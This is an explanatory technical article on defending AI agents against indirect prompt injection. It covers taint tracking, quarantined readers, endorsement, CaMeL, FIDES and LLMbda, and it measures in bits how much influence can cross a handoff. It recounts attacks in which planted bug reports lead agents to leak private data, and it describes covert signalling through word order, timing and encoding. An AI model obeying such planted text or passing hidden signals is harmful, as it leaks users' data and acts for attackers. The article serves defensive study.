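# Passing information from a context that has read untrusted text into a clean one

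## Why a context that has read untrusted text cannot simply be reused

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software, called the harness, that lets the model use tools to do things like search a mailbox, open a web page or change a file. The model itself only reads and produces text. Its context is the text it reads before producing its next output, and the harness rebuilds that context at every step.

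In the agent loop described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the context begins with a system message from the developer and a user message that sets the task. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and gives the model the whole history again as a single string. Everything the tools return stays in that string, whoever wrote it.

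For example, a software company might keep its code in a private repository and let anyone file bug reports in a public one. A stranger reports that exporting a document crashes when the file name contains an accented letter. A maintainer tells the company's agent to read the report and fix the bug. To do this, the agent must read the stranger's text and then edit code that the stranger isn't allowed to change.

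Besides describing a bug, the report might include a request to add a new account to the list of people who can publish releases. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads while doing its task.

Researchers have carried out attacks very close to this one. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers planted a malicious bug report in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports. The agent read the planted one, fetched data from the same account's private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, and published it in a public proposal for a code change. Thirteen months later, Levi's *GitLost* (2026) reported the same pattern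 in GitHub's own agent product, where a bug report that anyone could file led the agent to post the contents of a private repository as a public comment.

### Instructions and data arrive as one text

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains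 hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives both instructions as part of the same prompt.

Developers mark the parts of a context with tags, such as system, user and tool, and train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish text according to these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put text written by real users inside tool tags. On average, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model. The models seem to infer who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, which an attacker controls.

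The same measurement predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. Their classifiers covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work. Attacks have also succeeded against larger models, though. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

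### Taint only accumulates

A harness can record whether untrusted text could have steered the model, even though it cannot reliably tell whether the text did. Security engineers call this record taint. It marks any data that an untrusted source may have influenced, along with anything derived from that data.

Costa and colleagues give every message a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a rule for joining labels, written ⊔. Joining T with T gives T; joining anything with U gives U. If L(n) is the label of the context after n messages and m is the label of the next message, then

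L(n+1) = L(n) ⊔ m.

The model's output takes the combined label of everything the model has read, and the harness adds that output, with its label, to the history. No later message, however trustworthy, can change the label from U (untrusted) back to T (trusted). The paper also describes a finer version in which a label is the set of people who could have contributed to the text, and joining two labels means taking the union of their sets. When the company's agent opens the bug report, its context's label changes from {developer, maintainer} to {developer, maintainer, stranger}. Later joins cannot remove the stranger, because a union keeps every member of the sets it combines.

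The harness cannot make the context clean by deleting the bug report from the history after the agent has read it, because the agent's later messages came from a context that held the report and remain marked as tainted. Asking the model whether anything in the report has influenced it does not work either, because the answer would come from the same tainted context.

The label is deliberately conservative. An honest bug report taints a context as much as a hostile one, and the label stays whether or not an injection still has any effect. Costa and colleagues cite a less strict method from Siddiqui and colleagues, in which the system identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, so that the response can carry a less restrictive label. This helps when the response doesn't depend on the bug report, but here the fix does.

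With labels in place, the harness can stop the attack by permitting a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. David C relays a rule of thumb with much the same effect, from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that processes text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger cannot edit the private repository, so an agent that has read the stranger's report cannot either, which protects the company but leaves the bug unfixed.

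### What a new session may know

The obvious response is to read the report in one session, close it, and edit the code in a new one. Practical advice often relies on this.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

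- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate with the outside.

The words "change state" mean that the concern includes damage as well as theft. The bug-fixing agent needs all three properties. Meta requires a human or some other reliable check to supervise such an agent, unless it starts a new session with a fresh context window. Meta does not specify what information may be passed from the old session to the new one.

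If the new session receives only the maintainer's original request, it has to open the bug report again, which leaves it as tainted as the session it replaced. Passing along the old session's full notes would also taint it. Invariant Labs proposed limiting each session to one repository. That rule would have blocked the leak in their demonstration, but it would also block the maintainer's legitimate request, which requires the public repository for the report and the private one for the fix.

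Some tasks avoid this problem. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the newest bug report to the support team is data independent because the agent can make the same calls without reading the report. Fixing the bug is data dependent because different reports require different edits, so some information from the report has to reach the context that does the editing.

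The handoff is the information passed from a tainted context to a clean one. A tainted context contains untrusted text or anything derived from it. A clean context contains only trusted material and whatever somebody has deliberately admitted. Admitting data requires a decision to treat it as trusted for a stated purpose, which security engineers call endorsement. If the handoff enters a new session without that decision, the new session is tainted too.

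### What can cross with a handoff

An attacker can get instructions, false facts or hidden information into a handoff, and a defence against one of these may do nothing about the others.

A familiar problem is that instructions in the untrusted text can pass into the clean context. For example, after processing a stranger's bug report, the reading context might write that exports crash on accented file names and that the fix also requires adding a new account to the release list. The editing context doesn't contain the original report, so the model may well treat the account request as part of its task. Removing every imperative would be a crude solution, because good bug reports use many imperatives, such as "open this menu" and "choose that option," to explain how to reproduce a bug.

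A false claim can do harm without containing an instruction. The stranger could write that the crash comes from a security check that rejects accented letters, and that the export works once the check is gone. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still pass this on in a faithful summary of the report. A model under an attacker's control can also invent falsehoods. Greshake and colleagues describe injected prompts that make a model summarise documents wrongly or hide particular sources. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the Rule of Two does not cover. That seems reasonable when a person reads the response, but much less so when the reader is a second context with permission to delete the security check.

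A message can carry hidden information even when everything it says is correct. Suppose the handoff names three affected files. They can be listed in six orders, all equally accurate, so a model that an attacker has steered can signal one of six values, about 2.6 bits, through the order alone. It can encode more in the wording and spacing. The signal needs a receiver, either a later model that responds to the pattern or an outsider who sees the list when the agent copies it into a public comment. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, includes cruder attacks that write their instructions in Base64 (a way of spelling out data in letters and digits) or as ASCII art. Filters that check meaning can miss these.

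### Steering and leaking

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which fails when an attacker steers what the agent does, from confidentiality, which fails when secrets leak. Costa and colleagues write a separate policy for each. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if it comes from trusted material, and the confidentiality policy allows a message to go out only if all its recipients may read its contents.

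The integrity policy protects more on its own than the confidentiality policy does. With only the confidentiality policy, an attacker can still steer the agent, though not into sending secrets to the wrong people. With only the integrity policy, the agent may still disclose a secret, but it does so from a context that no untrusted text has entered, so the user presumably wanted the disclosure. In both GitHub cases, the attacker steered the agent first and the leak followed. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 30 describe attacks on integrity and 4 describe attacks on confidentiality. Integrity is also the main concern in handoffs, because the clean context, with all its privileges, could end up doing what the attacker wanted.

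### How researchers score a defence

An agent that refuses every request is immune to injection but completes no legitimate tasks. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks it completes.

Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces. Each has working tools, realistic data and marked places where an attacker's text can appear, such as the body of an email.

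| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | A user task | An attacker goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website | Send Alice a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
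| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill described in a text file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a more recent count of over 900. Ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether the money moved, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects.

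An attack success rate describes a model in a particular set-up. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed the same attack text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 did so in 54.9% of cases with the output and 6.8% with the description. A bug report reaches an agent as tool output, but a handoff reaches a clean context by a different route, so these figures don't predict how often an attack would succeed through a handoff.

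Utility figures can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. A defence that hides or discards outside text loses little utility on those tasks but would fail on the bug report. Newer benchmarks are designed to correct this. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one, AgentDyn, whose longer tasks include work on GitHub and contain helpful third-party instructions.

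### What a good handoff has to achieve

A procedure reads the untrusted text x and derives a handoff h from it. The clean context receives the user's request and h, but never x. The handoff has to contain enough for the clean context to complete the request. The range of behaviour that a stranger can cause in the clean context by varying x should also be as small as possible.

When a task depends on untrusted data, the agent's behaviour has to vary with that data. A stranger who reports a different bug should get a different edit. The designer can still decide whether the stranger can choose among a few repairs to the export function or among everything the agent has permission to do. The handoff's capacity, which is the largest number of bits it can carry, limits how many options the stranger can choose from.

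## Measuring how much influence crosses the boundary

The strictest limit is to allow untrusted text no influence at all. Security researchers call this noninterference, meaning that changing the untrusted input must never change the trusted output. *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity* (Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld) contrasts it with another meaning of integrity, the preservation of an invariant, such as a rule that a ledger must balance. A ledger can balance even if an attacker chose every payment in it, so noninterference is the relevant meaning for handoffs.

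Write f(t, x) for the trusted output that a system produces from trusted input t and untrusted text x. Noninterference requires

f(t, x) = f(t, x′) for every t, x and x′.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore compares probabilities, requiring each trusted output to be as likely with x as with x′. The paper makes the standard allowance that untrusted input may affect whether the program finishes. It proves that the resulting gap between the two output distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing.

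A handoff that satisfied noninterference would be useless for the bug report, or for any other task that depends on the untrusted text. The clean context would behave the same way whichever report had been read. If two reports needed different edits, its chances of making the right edit for each would add up to at most 100%, so for at least one of them the chance would be 50% or less.

A designer can still require noninterference everywhere except at the handoff, so that untrusted text can affect what the agent does only through the handoff.

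### Endorsement as a deliberate exception

Programs that handle secrets have the same difficulty. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, which is information about the password. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006) conclude in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that noninterference is too strong in practice. They use a language with an explicit operation, declassify, for releasing a secret. An attacker may get this operation to release more than the designer intended.

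Zdancewic and Myers had earlier proposed a condition called robust declassification. An attacker must not be able to affect whether the program releases information, or what information it releases. Myers and colleagues illustrate it with a one-line program:

`if x then y := declassify(z) else skip`

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and even without changing x, an attacker who can copy another secret into z controls what is released. If the attacker can change neither x nor z, the declassification is robust, and an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches. The designer then only has to check what the program releases when nobody attacks it, which is much less work than considering every possible attack.

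Endorsement is the corresponding operation for integrity. Myers and colleagues add it to their language and prove a weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, for programs that use it.

The robustness condition has to be modified for handoffs. A stranger who files a bug report will influence the answer that the program endorses, since the answer is about their report, but they should not influence the decision to endorse it. A maintainer might decide in advance to endorse only the answer to "which component crashes?" If the model that read the report instead decides which of its findings to trust, the stranger may control that decision.

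### The endorse rule in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. U means untrusted and S means secret. In one example, an agent acknowledges an email and puts the email's category in the subject line. A function called quarantine opens a side conversation, clears it, gives the model the email there and returns only the reply. The reply is labelled U, so the function that sends mail rejects it as a subject line. The program maps the reply to one of a few fixed tags and endorses the result as trusted. In their sample run, the agent sends a message with the subject "general" and the body "Acknowledged."

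The endorse operation takes a target label and a value. It leaves the value alone and computes a new label in two parts:

- integrity of the result = integrity of the control path ⊔ integrity of the target;
- secrecy of the result = secrecy of the control path ⊔ secrecy of the value.

In the first line, the control path's label records what kind of data led the program to this instruction. If that data was untrusted, the control path carries U, and so does the result. The second line means that endorsing a password doesn't make it public.

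Suppose a program endorses the word "approve" if a report sounds urgent and the word "reject" otherwise. The programmer wrote both words, but the stranger chose between them by making the report sound urgent, so the result is as untrusted as the report. Without this part of the rule, a program could copy any untrusted value into trusted storage by testing it one bit at a time and endorsing a constant in each branch.

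A programmer who wants to endorse only answers on an approved list can easily make the mistake of checking the list before endorsing. The endorsement then has no effect, because the check reads the untrusted answer and everything inside the branch runs on a tainted control path. Garby and colleagues instead endorse a copy of the answer unconditionally, then compare that copy with the list. If it matches, the program uses the copy. Otherwise, it returns the original, which still carries U. This works because the programmer decides to endorse before any untrusted text can affect the decision.

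Tracking control paths is hard to get right. In the CaMeL defence, a model that never sees untrusted data writes a program, and an interpreter tracks labels while the program runs. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. For example, a program can set a public variable to "true", then change it to "false" if a secret condition fails. When the condition holds, the second assignment never runs, so the variable keeps its public label, but its value reveals the secret.

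LLMbda's rule has its own gap when endorsements are chained. A program might build code from data it has endorsed, and that code would run on a trusted control path with full power to endorse other things. Garby and colleagues close this gap by putting an additional mark, E, on anything that has been endorsed. A wrapper blocks the endorsement of any value that already carries E, and the parser rejects model-written code that contains an endorse instruction. They have not yet formalized what the wrapper guarantees.

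They also tested an agent written in the language, without these extra restrictions, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In runs without an attack, removing endorsement lowered the number of successes from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Each set of 48 runs was 16 tasks repeated three times, so the size of the loss is uncertain. No attack succeeded with either model, with or without endorsement.

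Many of the values this agent endorses are account numbers and payment amounts taken from files, with no short list of possibilities. Garby and colleagues justify these endorsements on the grounds that a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file has already chosen to trust the file. The request justifies paying the bill, but it doesn't limit which account number a tampered file can supply.

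### Counting the possible handoffs

Short lists do allow a numerical limit. Let X be the untrusted text, H the handoff, A the actions of the clean context, and R the user's request. If H can take N values, and X can affect A only through H, then

I(X; A | R) ≤ I(X; H | R) ≤ log₂ N bits.

I is mutual information, the average number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The first inequality holds because nothing the clean context does with H can add information about X that H didn't contain (the data-processing inequality). The second holds because a message with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely. The clean context can receive only N different handoffs, so it has at most N different patterns of behaviour, however many reports a stranger could write.

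For several handoffs the limits add up. If the first can take N₁ values, the second N₂, and so on to the kth, there are at most N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₖ sequences, and the capacity is

log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ Nₖ.

This holds even when the agent chooses each question based on earlier answers, because each new question multiplies the number of possible answer sequences by at most the number of answers it allows. Small handoffs can therefore add up to a large one. Even though each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, an agent that asked 27 such questions about an eight-digit account number could end up with any number the stranger chose.

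The harness has to fix k, or at least count it, because small leaks add up over repeated runs. CaMeL's policy check reveals one bit about a secret each time it blocks or allows a program, a leak that many security systems tolerate. But the loop that retries failed programs sits outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker who can keep triggering retries can extract the whole secret, one bit per run. A handoff has the same weakness if an unclear answer makes the agent ask again without limit.

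### A reader with three possible answers

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running agents, illustrates this arithmetic with an agent that sorts bug reports anyone can write. The agent calls a small program instead of opening the report itself. The program fetches the page and starts a fresh model with no project files or network access. It asks this quarantined model only whether the report describes a regression (a fault in something that used to work) in the parser. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", turns any other reply, failure or timeout into "unclear", and passes only the resulting word to the agent.

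A hostile page can take over the quarantined model completely, but the model has no powers to misuse, and the program discards it when the call ends. The attacker can only choose which of the three words the model returns, and that choice carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Over 20 calls there are 3²⁰ possible sequences of words, about 3.5 billion, which is 31.7 bits.

| What reaches the clean context | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
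| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.58 |
| Yes, no or unclear, with a visible fast or slow reply | 6 | 2.58 |
| An eight-digit account number | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |
| Twenty answers of yes, no or unclear | 3,486,784,401 | 31.7 |

Turning failures into "unclear" keeps the number of possible outcomes at three. If the agent could also see an error message, a page could produce a fourth outcome by crashing the reader. If the agent could read the error text, there might be thousands. LLMbda's list wrapper has a small version of this problem, because an answer off the list stays untrusted and a later tool call may refuse it. If anything in the clean context can detect the refusal, a list of n tags gives the attacker n + 1 outcomes.

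The designer also has to write the options before the quarantined model reads the page. Eisenach and colleagues make a similar point about secrets, in a design they haven't yet implemented: choosing from a menu of N options carries log₂ N bits only if the recipient understands the menu independently, and option text derived from a secret counts in full. If a quarantined model instead proposes three repairs and the clean agent picks one, the text of all three proposals has crossed the boundary.

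L3M doesn't force anyone to use this arrangement. An agent that calls the reader and then opens the page itself has gained nothing.

### Channels that nobody intended

The figure of 1.58 bits assumes that the page can't reach the agent by another route. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) lists ways in which such an assumption fails. In the paper, a customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from sending the data to the program's owner.

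A program that is forbidden to send messages can still leak data. Its owner receives a bill for the service, and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", in Lampson's estimate, but eliminating it takes much more. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, while a second program measures the slowdown. Lampson called a route like this, which wasn't meant to carry information, a covert channel. It may be slow and noisy, but with suitable coding some information gets through as long as the effect isn't zero.

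Lampson proposes letting the customer set everything that outsiders can observe, including the bill, and having the operating system enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. Enforcement can take substantial resources, so Lampson also offers a less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

The three-word reader is a confined program in this sense, except that the attacker wants to get information in rather than out. The permitted word corresponds to the bill. Response time, token counts and the number of retries are possible covert channels, and Eisenach and colleagues exclude side channels from the protection they claim for L3M. Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Discarding the quarantined model meets that requirement, but a cache or notes file shared between readers would let one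 hostile page influence the answers about other pages.

Timing is probably less dangerous here than in Lampson's setting, where the owner of a leaking program is watching for a signal and knows how to decode it. A clean model doesn't monitor timing for a signal, and it usually has no record of how long a call took. But the harness may react to timing. If it runs three readers at once and lists their answers in the order they finish, a page that slows its own reader can change that order. Waiting for all three and sorting the answers by report number removes that channel.

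### Measuring influence inside a program

Counting the values that a format allows gives an upper limit, because a program may be able to produce far fewer of them. *Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) describes a tool that measures how much an attacker's input affects real programs. The measure, called channel capacity, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs that the attacker can cause. For example, a program with a 32-bit output field has a capacity of one bit if the attacker can make it produce only two values.

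Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, extended this to programs that involve chance and to trusted inputs that vary. They call their measure contamination and define it as

C = I(U_in; T_out | T_in),

where U_in is the untrusted input, T_out the trusted output and T_in the trusted input. If a program combines one secret-looking random bit from an attacker with one trusted bit by exclusive or (output 1 if the two differ, 0 if they match), anyone who knows the trusted bit and the output can work out the attacker's bit, so the contamination is one bit. Reversing the roles of the labels turns the formula into the standard measure of how much a program leaks about a secret.

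Clarkson and Schneider also show why adding up the bits revealed in separate runs can overstate the total. If one run reveals the last bit of an attacker's input and the next reveals the last two, the sum is three bits, but the runs together reveal only two because both include the last bit. For the same reason, the sum over k handoffs is a safe upper limit but can exceed the actual total.

Their measure is an average, so taking it over ordinary traffic can badly understate what an attacker can do. If a reader answers "yes" to one honest report in a hundred and "no" to the rest, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. But an attacker who has learned how to force a "yes" can do so every time. Capacity avoids this error because it is the maximum over every way the attacker could choose inputs.

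A measure of contamination also misses suppression, Clarkson and Schneider's term for the loss of information that a correct output would have contained. A program that returns the trusted value next to the attacker's value has only contamination, since the right answer is still there, while a program that adds random noise to the trusted value has only suppression. When a hostile page makes the three-word reader answer "no" about a real parser regression, both occur, because the attacker has chosen the answer and the maintainers don't learn about the regression from it.

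*Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, 2015) later introduced a tool that calculates both measures for programs in a small language. This kind of analysis is less suited to a model that reads hostile text. It is safer to assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output the format permits. The right measure of capacity is then the number of permitted values.

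### What a number of bits says about harm

The number of bits that cross the boundary doesn't determine how much harm they can do. Suppose an agent asks a quarantined model whether an invoice matches a purchase order, and pays two million dollars if the answer is yes. An attacker who controls that one-bit answer can steal the money. If another agent copies a thousand characters of a stranger's text into an archive that nobody opens, and each character is one of 64 symbols chosen at random, it transfers 6,000 bits and harms nobody. Clarkson and Schneider explicitly accept this consequence of measuring contamination as the amount of untrusted material in an output, whatever the recipient does with it.

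*Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025), a paper on ranking software bugs, raises the same objection. It criticises Newsome, McCamant and Song's measure for treating all values as equally dangerous. The paper instead proposes examining the set of values an attacker can reach, so that an analyst can judge which of them matter.

The objection is easy to state exactly. Let L(h) be the loss if the clean context receives handoff h. An attacker who can choose freely among the permitted handoffs can cause a loss of

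max L(h), taken over all permitted h.

The number of permitted handoffs doesn't appear in this expression. Cutting the options from a hundred to two doesn't help if one of the two releases the payment, and adding a harmless option doesn't hurt. Costa and colleagues let a policy admit values of small types, such as yes-or-no answers, reasoning that little influence can pass through them. Such values do carry little information, but the policy still has to consider what each answer triggers.

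A small bound in bits also makes it practical to check every possible handoff. If there are only three, a designer can ask what the agent would do if an attacker had picked each one. In the bug-sorting example, a false "yes" wastes a maintainer's afternoon, and a false "no" hides a fault until somebody reports it again. In the invoice example, the designer would see immediately that "yes" is too powerful and could require a second check before payment. Twenty reports with three possible answers each have 3.5 billion combinations, but if each answer affects only its own report, the designer can mostly consider three cases, plus a few combinations such as an attacker suppressing every report of the same fault.

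Low capacity also prevents attackers from supplying details. A single yes-or-no answer can't convey the eight-digit account number needed to send money to a new account. An attacker limited to that answer can approve a payment somebody has already set up, but can't redirect it unless the clean context takes the account number from another untrusted source. This protection weakens as answers accumulate, and it disappears once the handoff includes a field for the account number. A paragraph of free prose can take too many values for anyone to examine them all.

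## Passing a reference instead of the content

A model can handle text without reading it. For example, to forward an email, an agent needs only a name for the email and a tool that sends the content stored under that name. Such a name is an opaque variable. Ordinary software stores the content, and the model that chooses actions can pass the name to a tool but can't read the content.

If the model receives the same name whatever the stranger wrote, the handoff can take only one value, and its capacity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The attacker loses control over which actions the agent takes, but the content still reaches the tool, so the attacker may keep some control over what those actions contain.

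### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller runs the tools, stores the results and passes messages between the models.

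Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which outputs a command to fetch one email and store it as $VAR1. The controller runs the command without showing the privileged model any of the email's text. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller replaces $VAR1 with the email's text, sends the request to the quarantined model, stores the reply as $VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model outputs a command to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary on the user's screen.

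An email with an instruction to delete every message can corrupt the quarantined model's summary. But that model can't delete anything, and the privileged model never reads the instruction. Willison allows the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only if software can check it against a fixed set of categories.

The protection depends on the controller's code. If an error message quoted part of the email, for example, the privileged model would read untrusted text. Willison worried that developers would make mistakes like this as they added features, and called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complex and makes the assistant worse to use. A hijacked quarantined model could also trick the user by encoding a private email as a block of letters and digits, then telling the user to paste it into a website in exchange for a funny picture.

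### Tracking where each value came from

The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not their details. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from Google DeepMind, illustrates this with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to read the notes, extract both items, fetch the document and send it. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model sees only a variable name, so its correct plan would then send the document to the attacker.

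The paper introduced CaMeL to deal with this. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of the language Python. A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Bob's address?", notes)
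title = ask_reader("Document Bob wants?", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter (software that runs the program step by step) holds the values and records how each one depends on the others. Here it records that `address` came from `notes`. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags, called capabilities, that the interpreter attaches to every value to record its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

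A policy for sending email could allow known addresses and ask the user about any others. A hijacked reader can still put a false address in the variable, but it can't change the record that the address came from the notes. A policy can also check that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment.

Because the program exists before any untrusted text arrives, other software can check the whole plan in advance. CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, so if disconnecting a computer from the network requires approval, it detects a missing approval only when it reaches that call. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that, before anything runs, converts the program into a finite set of states and checks rules that span several steps. It treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

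The CaMeL paper reports that the approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attack cases succeeded, but the system completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start accepting everything. CaMeL also assumes that the initial request is safe, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as a gap, along with manipulated outputs and side channels. There is no proof that CaMeL's tracking catches every flow, and Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

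### Hiding only what would taint the context

CaMeL's privileged model writes a program before it sees any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. Its planner is the part of the harness that decides what the model sees and what happens next.

When a tool returns a result, a step called HIDE shows the model only the parts whose labels are no more restrictive than the current context's label. It stores each of the other parts, with its label, in a new variable and shows the model the variable's name. In a list of emails, the model might see the trusted dates but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

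HIDE keeps the context clean by letting through only material whose label m satisfies m ⊑ L(n), so the joining rule L(n+1) = L(n) ⊔ m leaves the context's label unchanged. If the context already has the label U, HIDE shows untrusted emails in full, because hiding them would no longer protect anything.

When the model makes a tool call, a second step, EXPAND, replaces each variable name with the stored value and keeps that value's label. The decision to make the call can therefore be trusted even if one of its arguments is untrusted. For example, a policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body.

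The model can also call `query_llm`, which sends stored content and a question to a quarantined model and puts the answer in another variable. The `inspect` tool reveals a variable's content, and the context then takes on that content's label.

### Tasks that work by reference

Costa and colleagues work through a request to read the top three emails and send them to a user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model makes two calls:

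1. `read_emails(number=3)`, which returns only the name `#read_emails_0`;
2. `send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)`.

A basic planner would make the same two calls, but it would read the emails before making the second, so a policy that requires trusted actions would reject that call. If the user wants a summary, FIDES adds a `query_llm` call between the two and sends the variable that holds the answer.

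These tasks are data independent, meaning that one sequence of actions works whatever the data contain. Formally, let D be the set of possible states of the data, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task, counting tool calls and the final response but ignoring queries to the model. The task is data independent if

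⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all d in D.

Reading three emails and sending them by name works for any mailbox, so that sequence is in every S(d).

"Do the tasks listed in this note" fails the test. One note may ask the agent to pay a bill and another to book a room, and no single sequence of actions is right for both. A model that sees only `#read_note_0` can't tell which note it has. It can guess, or it can inspect the note, which taints its context. A CaMeL program could include branches for paying bills and booking rooms, but it couldn't carry out a task that its privileged model hadn't anticipated. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a fundamental limitation of both systems.

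Whether a task is data independent also depends on how much work the quarantined model does. An agent could give that model a stranger's bug report and the relevant source code, store its reply as `#patch`, and apply `#patch` to a private repository. The agent would then make the same calls for any report. But if the report hijacks the quarantined model, the patch could contain anything, including a backdoor. A policy that accepts only trusted code would block the attack, but it would also block a legitimate fix.

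Costa and colleagues classified all 97 AgentDojo user tasks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Workplace | Reference alone is enough | Reference plus a quarantined reader | Next action depends on content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

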